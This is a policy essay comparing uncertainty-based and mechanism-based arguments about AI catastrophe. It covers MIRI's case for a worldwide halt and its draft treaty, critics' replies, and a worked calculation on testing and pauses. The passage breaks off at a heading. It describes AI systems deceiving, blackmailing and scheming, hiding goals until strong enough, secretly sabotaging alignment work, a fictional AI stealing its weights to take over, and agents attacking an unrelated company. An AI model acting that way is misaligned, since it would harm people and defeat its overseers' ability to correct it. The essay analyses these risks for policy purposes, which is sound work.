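# What AI policies follow from uncertainty about catastrophe, and what from a confident account of how it happens

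## Two kinds of argument and the range of policies

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build AI systems that equal or surpass people at most mental work. Some researchers, politicians and heads of these companies believe that such systems could cause a catastrophe, ranging from a lasting loss of human control to the death of everyone. They worry mainly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They disagree about what to do. Some ask for safety research, testing, monitoring and commitments to stop if danger signs appear, while others want governments to stop the work worldwide.

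Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, contrasted these two camps in a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in AI safety. Alexander wrote that most people in the field, himself included, are unsure what will happen and put the chance that AI turns on humanity catastrophically at 5, 15 or 30 percent. They want to keep AI companies honest, help the responsible ones stay competitive, and study how AI systems come to have goals. They would leave stronger measures until the dangerous systems are closer and easier to understand. MIRI, he wrote, considers this far too weak, does not count on a warning clear enough to justify waiting, and wants an immediate ban on research that makes AI more capable. He guessed that MIRI puts the chance that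 AI wipes out humanity at 95 to 99 percent.

Both ranges are Alexander's. His range for the moderates loosely describes a crowd, and his range for MIRI is a guess about an institute that he says is cagey about its number. Soares has since given a figure. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* reports that he told an interviewer in October 2026 that he puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 50 percent, and that he does not think it inevitable. This neither confirms nor refutes Alexander's guess, because 95 percent is also "above 50" and the two numbers may measure different things. The book's title is about what happens *if* someone builds superintelligence, whereas Soares's figure also depends on whether anyone builds it in time. A person who is 95 percent sure of the conditional claim, and thinks there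 is a 60 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence this decade, arrives at about 57 percent.

### The two arguments

A mechanism-based argument describes the steps by which advanced AI would cause catastrophe and claims that those steps are likely. In one well-known version, developers train a system to achieve many goals in many settings. Because gaining power helps with nearly all of these goals, the system learns to seek power in general, and it takes power from humans once it is capable enough. MIRI's argument is longer and relies more on how training shapes an AI's goals.

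An uncertainty-based argument holds that present knowledge cannot rule out catastrophe, and that this alone calls for action. Senator Bernie Sanders argued roughly this way in November 2026. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he cited the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and pointed to leading scientists' fear that AI could slip out of human control. His appeal did not include an account of how that would happen.

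Few people rely on the second argument alone because, as Alexander points out in his review, we cannot rule out many kinds of disaster. He lists falling sperm counts, collapsing birth rates and the death of insects, each with advocates who say that even a 5 or 10 percent risk would justify drastic change. Most people respond by waiting and watching. That can be wise, since the panic over overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions, but it was a mistake in the weeks before COVID spread beyond China. Anyone who wants action on AI in particular has to explain how it differs from these other risks, and the explanation usually includes at least a rough account of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

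Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, combines both kinds of argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He rejects the power-seeking argument, which he thinks is a vague conceptual story mistaken for proof. He says it wrongly assumes that an AI model will pursue one narrow goal with perfect consistency, when in practice models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He then offers what he calls a more moderate version: models already show deception, blackmail, scheming and other behaviour that nobody intended; some of this behaviour will be coherent and persistent; some will be destructive; and as models grow more capable, the destruction could reach humanity as a whole. "We don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens," Amodei writes, but he tells several. A model might learn rebellion from science fiction, decide that humans deserve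 extermination for how they treat animals, or come to believe that it is inside a video game and can win by defeating everyone else.

Amodei does not claim that any one of these stories is likely, so his argument falls nearer the uncertainty-based end, though it also relies on things that researchers have seen models do. Alexander's case is similar. He begins with steps that MIRI would recognise (developers cannot yet give AI specific goals, AI is getting smarter quickly, and smarter creatures tend to displace others) and concludes only that it is hard to put the chance of the full nightmare within a decade below 5 or 10 percent. He and MIRI differ partly in how likely they think the steps are.

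### Probability, confidence and mechanism

People who argue about AI risk often fail to distinguish how probable catastrophe is, how sure they are of that probability, and whether they can say how the catastrophe would happen. These are easy to tell apart in other fields. If a new drug had killed six of the first ten patients who took it, anyone would give the eleventh a high chance of dying, even if no doctor knew why the others had died. Astronomers can describe how a large asteroid impact would kill people, but they think one is very unlikely this century.

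The same holds for AI. A legislator might put the probability of catastrophe at 60 percent because the researchers she trusts do, without being able to name a single step that would lead to it. Amodei can explain the power-seeking story step by step, but he denies that it makes catastrophe probable.

Confidence in a figure is harder to spot, because people can give the same figure with different degrees of confidence. Suppose two people both put the risk at 20 percent. One has studied the matter for years and doesn't expect to learn anything soon that would change her estimate much. The other thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or 38 percent, which averages to 20, and believes that a few years of tests would show which. If both had to choose a policy today and could never revise it, and both weighed outcomes simply by their probability, this difference would not matter.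 It matters if they can learn something before they decide, because the tests would be very useful to the second person and of little use to the first. Decision theorists call this the value of information, meaning how much better someone expects a decision to turn out because they learned something before making it. Much of what Alexander's moderates want is meant to produce this kind of learning, which helps only if the answer arrives while there is still time to use it.

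A flat prediction can hide how confident the speaker is. Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares often call them overconfident. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, an essay replying to one such critic, says their book argues only that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should be more than 90 percent sure of this. The distinction is sound, since an engineer who says that a bridge will fall has not yet said how sure he is. But it is not much help to a government weighing a worldwide halt, which needs to know how far it can rely on the prediction. Being 30 percent confident in it may call for different policies than being 95 percent confident.

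The probability of catastrophe also depends on policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei objects to the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. Soares must believe something similar, or he would have no reason to campaign for a halt. So a figure of 20 percent is incomplete on its own. It could mean 20 percent if companies carry on as they are, or 20 percent after all the safeguards the speaker expects them to adopt, and people who quote such figures seldom say which.

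### From full speed to a permanent stop

In 2023 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, set out five options during an online debate about pausing AI. Ordered by strictness, they are:

| Policy | What happens | What changes or ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Companies scale up as fast as they can, test for safety only where testing does not get in the way, and release models openly | No planned end |
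| Learning by deployment | Companies release systems, watch for harm, then add protections or withdraw the system | Harm that shows up in use |
| Conditional pause | Work continues until a model reaches a set level of danger in standard tests, then stops | The developer gives sufficient evidence that the harm will not occur |
| Unconditional temporary pause | Governments ban models above a set amount of computing power now, whatever tests show | Other rules replace the ban, or somebody breaks it |
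| Permanent stop | Governments ban new frontier models, and also research on new designs, training methods and better chips | No planned end |

The conditional pause depends on evaluations, which are tests that developers or outsiders run to find dangerous capabilities or tendencies in an AI system. The capability or result that triggers the pause is called the tripwire. Shah's example was a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. A company would have to stop once its model could do, say, 80 percent of the necessary subtasks with 80 percent reliability. A company can also bind itself through an if-then commitment, a promise to have specified protections in place before it continues with a model that shows a specified capability.

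The size limit in Shah's unconditional pause falls over time. He supposed that the resources needed to destroy the world shrink by roughly a factor of three each year. A ban that began just above GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would then have to cover systems a tenth of that size after two years, and more people can build smaller systems in secret.

MIRI's proposal falls between the last two rows. Alexander describes the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want as lasting decades rather than forever, which makes it a halt, meaning an open-ended worldwide stop on building more capable AI. The ban would not cover all AI. IBTimes UK reports that Soares wants governments to end the training of general-purpose systems and wants researchers to turn to specialised ones, such as those for cancer research and safer self-driving cars.

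The list omits the option of going slower without stopping, which has since become prominent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable, but insisted that he did not mean a halt to training. NDTV Profit, in *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, describes one possible form of this, a system of checkpoints that comes close to Shah's conditional pause. A model that reached a given level of capability could advance no further until its developer had evidence of specific safety properties. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further and argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed,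 he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing to China. President Trump is near the other end of the range. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

The table does not rank people by how worried they are. Shah thought full speed was bad, learning by deployment was better, and a conditional pause was much better still. He ranked the stricter temporary pause clearly below the conditional one, and was unsure whether it was better than learning by deployment. He wrote that a permanent stop might be the best outcome, at least in some forms, because a world able to coordinate on it could probably handle its other problems too, but he set it aside as unrealistic.

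Research funding, evaluations and monitoring do not have a row of their own because they are compatible with most of the other policies. They conflict only with the policies at the two extremes. A full-speed policy would drop evaluations whenever they slow a company down, and Shah's strictest version of a permanent stop would forbid even studying how existing models behave. Between these extremes, people who disagree about pausing can agree about testing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and Lifland wants one at once, yet Lifland supports the risk assessments, mandatory testing and outside evaluators inside companies that Amodei proposes. Support for safety testing is therefore weak evidence of a person's position on stopping.

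### Does the argument fix the policy?

Arguments from uncertainty can also lead to a pause or a ban, although Alexander's contrast suggests that uncertain people ask for incremental measures and confident people for a ban. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, whose appeal Common Dreams also reports, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. She pointed to the warnings of engineers and scientists but did not describe how a catastrophe would happen. Lifland argues for an early pause in large part because of what people do not know. He doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system.

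Amodei's shift during 2026 supports the same conclusion. In January he favoured limited rules while evidence came in, and by September he wanted the whole industry to slow down, though he had not become convinced that disaster was likely. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company unconnected to their task. The attack is evidence about the size of the risk, so his estimate of the risk may have changed along with his policy. But he also explained that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak models of that time. That reason concerns what a pause would achieve, and a person could accept or reject it however worried they were about catastrophe.

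A simple calculation shows how much such premises matter. Let *r*₀ be the probability of catastrophe on the present course, *r*₁ the probability under a halt, *L* the loss if catastrophe comes, and *C* the cost of the halt itself. Someone who weighs outcomes by their probability should prefer the halt when

(*r*₀ − *r*₁) × *L* > *C*.

In an invented example, one person puts the present risk at 10 percent and thinks a halt would cut it to 1 percent. Another puts it at 95 percent but expects secret projects to defeat any halt, so that the risk would fall only to 90 percent. If *L* and *C* are the same for both, the first person has the stronger reason to want a halt, because they expect it to lower the risk by nine percentage points and the second person expects only five. Shah reasoned the same way in 2023 when he wrote that becoming much more hopeful or much more gloomy about alignment would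 not change his opinion on pausing, because that opinion depends on whether a pause does better than the alternative.

The kind of argument can still matter because an account of how catastrophe happens may also indicate which remedies would work. If the account includes an AI that hides its goals until it is strong enough to act, tests may never trigger a conditional pause, which makes such a pause much less appealing whatever the probabilities are. An argument from uncertainty cannot supply that detail, but it cannot rule it out either. Amodei himself warns that dangerous traits may arise in training and go undetected in tests, and he still supports testing. Whether a confident account of the mechanism leads to a halt, and whether uncertainty can justify anything as strong as a pause, depends on what each side can show about the effect and drawbacks of stopping, the chance of a timely warning,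 and who has to prove their case first.

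## The case for a worldwide halt: a confident account of how catastrophe happens

MIRI spent most of its history on technical research into alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its developers intend. From mid-2023 it shifted towards policy and public persuasion, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains. Yudkowsky and Soares's book explains to general readers why MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. They expect somebody to build it unless governments step in, because companies are openly trying to and stand to profit, but they do not try to forecast when.

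### The argument in five premises

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Jakub Kraus, 2025), a review for the legal and security site Lawfare, explains the book's argument and quotes it at length. The argument has five premises.

1. Training does not let developers choose an AI's goals. Modern AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Engineers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, and an automatic process adjusts them until the system performs well. Nobody can read the finished numbers and tell how the system will behave, much as parents cannot read a child's character from its DNA. Goals appear anyway, because a system that training rewards for success learns to push towards success. Yudkowsky and Soares mean "wanting" only in the sense in which a chess program wants to win: it defends its pieces and lays traps.

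2. The goals that result differ from the intended ones. Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, but it left them with cravings that now send them to the supermarket for ice cream and Doritos. The authors expect training to miss its target in the same way. In one of their parables, developers train a chatbot called Mink to keep its users engaged. Once Mink is superintelligent, it finds that artificial chat partners suit it better than people do, and it kills everyone.

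3. A superintelligence with such goals could displace humanity, and would. People would not be the most efficient means to its ends, and they might get in the way by building a rival. The authors compare the fight to a cavalry regiment of 1825 meeting a modern army. An AI might think thousands of times faster than a person, copy itself in minutes and use science that nobody has yet discovered.

4. Nobody can correct the first failure. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but an AI able to defeat humanity would not allow a second attempt. Tests on weaker systems cannot settle the matter, because those systems were never in a position to win. The authors' comparison is a space probe, whose faults often show only after launch.

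5. The safety measures within reach are too weak. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its weights, can reveal a problem without showing how to fix it. AI systems might do the research instead, but the authors think that any AI good enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

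### Why the last premise carries the policy

If everything the book claims about goals, power and the single attempt is true, catastrophe is likely on the present course. A government could still respond with an enormous research programme. It has reason to prefer a halt only if that programme, together with testing and regulation, would not reduce the risk enough in time.

The inequality in the previous section compared a halt with the present course. A halt also has to beat the best package of lesser measures. Let *r*₂ be the probability of catastrophe under that package and *C*₂ its cost, and keep *r*₁, *L* and *C* for the risk under a halt, the loss from catastrophe and the cost of the halt. By the same reasoning as before, the halt is preferable when

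(*r*₂ − *r*₁) × *L* > *C* − *C*₂.

The risk on the present course does not enter the comparison between a halt and research and testing. In an invented example, that risk is 90 percent and a halt would cut it to 5. If research and testing would cut it to 6, a halt would reduce the risk by one percentage point more than they would. If they would cut it only to 85, the difference would be 80 points. Because extinction is so large a loss, even one point could be worth a great deal, but the case for a halt would then depend on a tiny difference between two very uncertain estimates. The 80-point difference follows only from the premise that safety measures are too weak.

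That premise concerns the time available. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think alignment is impossible. Alexander notes that they briefly suggest using the decades of the ban to enhance human intelligence and have the enhanced people work on the problem. The halt is therefore partly a research policy, based on the belief that research cannot solve alignment in time if companies keep moving at their present speed.

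### What the treaty would ban

In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues. It has fifteen articles, and its commentary draws heavily on nuclear and chemical arms control. The United States and China would lead the coalition and make up its first Executive Council, where each would hold a veto. A technical body would run inspections and adjust the treaty's limits. Scher and colleagues describe the draft's numbers as best guesses.

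The draft's central ban is on large training runs. It measures their size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training.

| Computing used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run beforehand, uses only approved techniques, and waits for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
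| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The cap is below the amount of compute companies already use to train models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models, and the technical body could make exceptions for some specialised systems.

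Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' capabilities rather than the computing used to train them, but nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. The cap therefore stops a training run before anyone has to find out whether the result is dangerous. This addresses two of the book's premises, that developers cannot choose what they get and that they cannot undo the first failure. A conditional pause, by contrast, requires someone to train the model before testing it.

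A cap does little if governments cannot find the chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites that inspectors can visit. The H100 is an Nvidia chip made for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would continuously check what the chips were doing, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not easily produce a banned model. The drafters expect sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult, so their 16-chip limit falls in the range that is hardest to detect. They accept this difficulty on the premise that a superintelligence could displace humanity, in which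 case a single secret project anywhere would defeat the purpose of the treaty.

Better algorithms would make these limits less effective, as Shah expected of any cap on size. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate the drafters cite, a run that takes two years on 16 H100s would take three days after five years. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone brought about two years' worth of improvement. A similar jump could make a permitted run dangerous with little warning, and on the book's premises nobody could recover from that.

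The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across machines in different places. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing whatever the technical body prohibits. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Applied research on drugs, materials or climate would stay legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

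Enforcement begins with diplomacy, trade restrictions and sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty authorises cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, including in countries that never joined, and members agree not to retaliate against a strike that meets its conditions. A country may leave with twelve months' notice, but it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and can still become a target. The drafters note that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty kept the number of nuclear states down even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea obtained weapons, but they think the world could not survive one comparable failure with superintelligence.

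The draft is weak at policing its two leading members, the United States and China. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires consensus in the Executive Council, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's intelligence services to watch the other. If one country found the other cheating and pressure failed, its remaining remedy would be force against a nuclear power.

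The treaty has no expiry date. Under the proposal, governments might lift the restrictions once alignment research has a years-long record of solving problems, experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation exist, and a cautious, globally monitored project is ready to take over. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, according to the proposal, but might be too short. These conditions follow from the premise that present safety measures are too weak, so the halt lasts until better ones exist.

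They fit less well with the premise that nobody can correct the first failure. During the halt, researchers could build a track record only with weaker systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold that success with those does not carry over to superintelligence. If they are right, a track record is poor grounds for ending the halt, and researchers would need evidence from a much deeper theory of how AI systems work. But if success does carry over to a useful degree, the lesser measures that Yudkowsky and Soares reject become more promising. The draft leaves the exact conditions open.

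### Doubts about the account

In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review in the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier argues that the book's chip controls follow from particular beliefs that it hardly defends. The main one is fast takeoff, a rapid jump from AI below human level to AI far above it, which she says gets two sentences in the introduction. Collier also worries about superintelligence, but she thinks that if AI improves continuously, each generation will resemble the last closely enough for people to learn from it, so they would have more than one attempt. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, but she disagrees.

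Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave the fuller reply in an online exchange with another critic, the philosopher Will MacAskill. He described a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but it eventually becomes large enough for a coup to succeed, and the general's earlier loyalty is poor evidence of what he will do then. Bensinger also compared gradual and sudden progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff and a 2,000-foot one, since either fall would be fatal.

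The analogy shows that slow growth does not remove the dangerous moment, but it leaves open how much a ruler could learn before then. A ruler who had watched the general for years, read his letters and tested him with false opportunities would still be taking a risk, but he might know much more than one who had met the general that morning. Kraus similarly complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a sharp division between AI weak enough to study and AI strong enough to kill everyone.

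Kraus calls the difficulty of alignment one of three unsettled questions. He doubts the comparison with evolution, because no engineer could pause evolution, examine the results and change the process. He also finds it hard to rule out that near-future AI systems will be clever enough to help with alignment research and well-behaved enough not to kill anyone. Collier adds that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write an AI's code by hand, so the fact that training "grows" modern systems can hardly have led him to it. She also notes that today's systems learn from human writing, and that when they misbehave the motives are usually easy to recognise. But she agrees that fixes that work on present chatbots may fail on more capable systems, so the chatbots' good behaviour is limited comfort.

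Kraus also asks whether a misaligned AI would win. The book devotes three chapters to a story in which an AI called Sable steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Each obstacle Sable overcomes is a place where people could add a defence, such as tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories, or cheap AI models that read everything a stronger model writes. Other AI systems might resist Sable too, although Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to side with each other against humans. The treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids part of this dispute by defining superintelligence as any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. This definition leaves open how soon continued training would produce such a system.

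Kraus's remaining question is about what happens before anyone builds superintelligence. In the Sable story, the company does no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and intelligence agencies mistake the AI's cyberattacks for human hacking. Kraus finds this implausible and expects visible harm to cause alarm and political responses. The events of 2026 give him some support, since an attack by OpenAI's agents was among Amodei's reasons for asking the industry to slow down. But this is far from showing that companies or governments will do enough.

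Some of these doubts weaken the case for a halt more than others. If an AI might turn out friendly, or might lose the fight, the risk is smaller than the book claims but may still be very large. But if people will have many attempts at alignment, ordinary research could succeed, and there is much less reason to think lesser measures are too weak.

### Are lesser measures too weak?

MacAskill, who would rather pursue many smaller measures at once, disputed that premise. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 1 to 10 percent and considers it enormously important. He pictures people aligning a system slightly below human level, using its help to align the next one, and continuing upwards. Bensinger had explained that MIRI considers present safety work insufficient, which is a weaker claim than calling it irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident of that, since the work includes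 whatever researchers could do with help from nearly human-level AI, and with extra time gained by restricting misaligned systems or making deals with them. If only a global moratorium could make a meaningful difference, all of this would have to leave the risk almost unchanged, even on average. MacAskill found no case for that in the book or in Bensinger's reply.

Bensinger, partly passing on a colleague's view, expects one of four results from asking slightly superhuman AI to solve alignment. The AI might admit that it is stumped; refuse to help or secretly work against its makers; be confidently wrong; or visibly get nowhere. He reasons that an AI too dim to notice that its own goals conflict with human ones is probably too dim for the job. The list omits systems that do limited pieces of research which people can check, and MacAskill and Kraus base their hopes largely on such systems.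 Bensinger presents the list as a guess, and his reasons do not rule these systems out.

He also points to how companies behave. They patch one fault at a time, and a patch may fail when a user switches to Portuguese. They withdraw safety promises that become inconvenient. This is good evidence that companies left to themselves will do too little, but weaker evidence for the claim the book's argument depends on, that nobody could do enough. If the problem is neglect, governments could force companies to do the safety work, and would need a halt only if that work would still fail.

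Bensinger also made an argument that needs far less confidence. He argued that MacAskill's hopes require gradual progress, enough time, useful AI assistants and careful companies. It is hard to be more than 90 percent sure of getting all of these, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin, and nobody would let their family board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. MacAskill answered that the book does not argue for a 10 percent chance of ruin. He wrote that a person could consistently believe that the risk is 10 percent and that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but that he knew of nobody who did. He also said that Bensinger had misread him, since he supports government monitoring of computing power and wants the world to be able to slow AI down.

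Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, rejects the book's central claim that superintelligence built on current trends is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. MacAskill rejects it too, and Shlegeris thinks the book fails to justify it. But he agreed that much weaker claims are the ones that mainly matter for decisions. Bensinger had listed several: that a slowdown or halt would be good in principle, that the companies are acting irresponsibly, that the world might want a halt at some point, and that governments should get involved and monitor computing power. Bensinger said that agreement on these mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk is 20 to 50 percent or something worse.

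Given Shlegeris's point, the camps disagree much less than they seem to. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent can support chip tracking, government oversight and preparations for a possible halt without sharing the book's confidence. Those measures are most of what governments could start soon. The weaker claims do not settle whether to begin a halt of several decades now, which also depends on how much the alternatives would reduce the risk.

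### MIRI's case in 2026

MIRI's own policy team argues from one of these weaker claims. In the version of the treaty paper that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, they say they will not fully defend their view of how hard alignment is. They instead give reasons to think that success is far from guaranteed, which they consider enough to justify the policy. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents put at least a 10 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable," they write, adding that society imposes strict safeguards against risks hundreds of times less likely that would kill millions of times fewer people. They do not offer 10 percent as their own estimate. Still, they argue that a halt is the only acceptable response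 to a risk that might be only 10 percent, which is much the same combination of beliefs that MacAskill had never met in a real person.

To argue for a halt from a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, they still have to reject the alternatives, which include licensing AI developers, strengthening defences and running a single joint international project. Their reason is that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. They allow that using AI to automate alignment research might work, but they call it an irresponsible gamble and think nobody should be very confident in it.

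This premise is softer than the book's. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the available measures are too weak. Scher and colleagues say only that nobody can be confident they are strong enough, which is much easier to defend, but the same doubt applies to the halt. The same paper warns that countries outside the treaty or secret state projects could defeat it, and that its chances of preventing this are hard to predict. If a lack of confidence is enough to reject automated alignment research, Scher and colleagues need to explain why it is not enough to reject the treaty. They could argue that the halt is the safer of two uncertain bets, but that would require comparing how much each would reduce the risk, and they do not estimate either.

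MIRI's more cautious wording came first. Four months before the book appeared, MIRI wrote in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that failure to solve safety problems "could" lead to extinction. The draft treaty that followed the book opens with alarm that superintelligence "would" kill everyone. MIRI seems to use the stronger claim to describe what it believes and the weaker one to explain why less convinced governments should act anyway.

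Its terms have barely changed either. Collier reports that the book proposes forbidding anyone to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without monitoring. The treaty drafted two months later allows 16 H100s and mentions that the limit could be tightened to eight. The 2026 version keeps the training thresholds, the 16-chip limit and the conditions for lifting the restrictions. Soares was still calling for a halt in October 2026.

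Scher and colleagues designed the treaty to control training and leave people largely free to run existing models. They warned that once a model can do a substantial part of AI research by itself, governments would also have to police what models do when they run, which would take more invasive inspection. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously have this ability. Amodei's later claim that AI has begun to speed up its own development suggests that this may have changed. If it has, a halt that began now would need stricter controls than those in MIRI's draft treaty.

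## The case for research, testing and conditional commitments: nobody knows how large the risk is

People who find MIRI's account unconvincing still need a policy that does tolerably well whether the danger turns out to be small or enormous. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) was an early attempt to write one. The company found it very difficult to predict how even near-future systems would behave, and preferred to prepare for several futures rather than only one. It described three scenarios that differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe.

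| Scenario | What is true | What Anthropic planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are already largely enough to prevent catastrophe | Help people put AI to good use sooner, and help policymakers deal with misuse and disruption |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Identify the dangers and find safe ways to train powerful systems |
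| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system far more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and sound the alarm, so that the world does not build such systems |

Anthropic's plan allowed for the possibility that the world would have to stop AI progress while researchers worked on safety, if the problem proved extremely hard but perhaps not impossible. In 2023 the company did not know whether a halt would be necessary, and it made finding out one of its top priorities.

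Much of the case for research and testing rests on the same reasoning. Stopping would be a serious mistake in the optimistic scenario, and carrying on would be fatal in the pessimistic one. Someone who could learn which scenario is true before choosing would avoid both mistakes.

### How much a test is worth

An invented example shows how large this benefit can be, and when it disappears. Suppose a planned AI system is either dangerous or safe. If it is dangerous and its developers carry on, catastrophe follows, with a loss of 1,000 in arbitrary units. A pause prevents the catastrophe but causes a loss of 200. A test causes a loss of 5. The table gives the average loss under four policies.

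| Policy | 10 percent chance of danger | 90 percent chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on without testing | 100 | 900 |
| Pause now | 200 | 200 |
| Run a perfect test, and pause if it finds danger | 25 | 185 |
| Run a test that misses half of all dangers, and pause if it finds one | 65 | 545 |

At a 10 percent chance of danger, carrying on without testing leads to a loss of 1,000 one time in ten, which averages 100. With a perfect test, the developers always lose 5 to testing and lose another 200 to a pause one time in ten, so the average is 5 + 0.1 × 200 = 25. The weak test misses half of the dangerous systems, which raises the average to 5 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 1,000) = 65. That is still lower than the 100 for carrying on without testing or the 200 for pausing at once.

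When the risk is 90 percent, the perfect test has little advantage over an immediate pause, because it nearly always leads to a pause anyway. The weak test is now much worse than pausing immediately, since it allows a catastrophe 45 times in 100.

The general formula is short. Let *p* be the chance that the system is dangerous, *m* the share of dangers that the test misses and *T* the cost of the test. As before, *L* is the loss from catastrophe, and *C* is now the cost of the pause. Testing first then costs, on average,

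*T* + *p* × [(1 − *m*) × *C* + *m* × *L*].

With the example's costs, anyone who puts the danger between about 0.6 and 97.5 percent does best to run a perfect test before deciding, so people can disagree widely about the risk and still agree on testing. If the test misses half of all dangers, the range shrinks to between 1.25 and 32.5 percent. Alexander's moderates, at 5 to 30 percent, fall inside that range, and the 95 to 99 percent that he attributes to MIRI falls outside it. The fit is partly luck, because the costs are invented, but the example shows that the two camps could agree about the quality of the tests, reason equally well, and still want different policies. For someone who puts the danger at 90 percent, a test would have to catch about 98 percent of dangers to be worth waiting for.

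Information is most valuable to someone who can't decide between carrying on and pausing. At a 20 percent chance of danger, both options have an average loss of 200, and a perfect test lowers that to 45.

The comparison also depends on the assumed cost of a pause and the loss from a catastrophe. At 10 percent, an immediate pause is better than the weak test only if the pause costs less than about 58, under a third of what the example assumes. But if catastrophe costs more than 3,700, an immediate pause is better than the weak test even at 10 percent. That loss is only 18.5 times the cost of the pause, and many people would consider human extinction far worse. The perfect test still costs 25 on average however large the loss, because it never lets a dangerous system through. So the larger the loss, the more the case for testing first depends on the quality of the tests.

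Real tests also produce false alarms. If the otherwise perfect test wrongly flagged one safe system in ten, its average loss at a 10 percent chance of danger would rise from 25 to 43. That is tolerable, but the example also leaves out that developers usually have to build a system before they can test it. Anthropic argued that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so safety researchers need access to the most capable models. Anthropic sells such models and so benefits from this conclusion, though it may be correct. If it is, the research creates some of the danger it is meant to measure. Suppose a dangerous system has a 5 percent chance of causing the catastrophe while researchers are still testing it. At a 10 percent chance of danger, the average loss with perfect testing rises only from 25 to 29. At 90 percent it rises from 185 to 221, and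 pausing now becomes the better choice.

### Acting early or waiting

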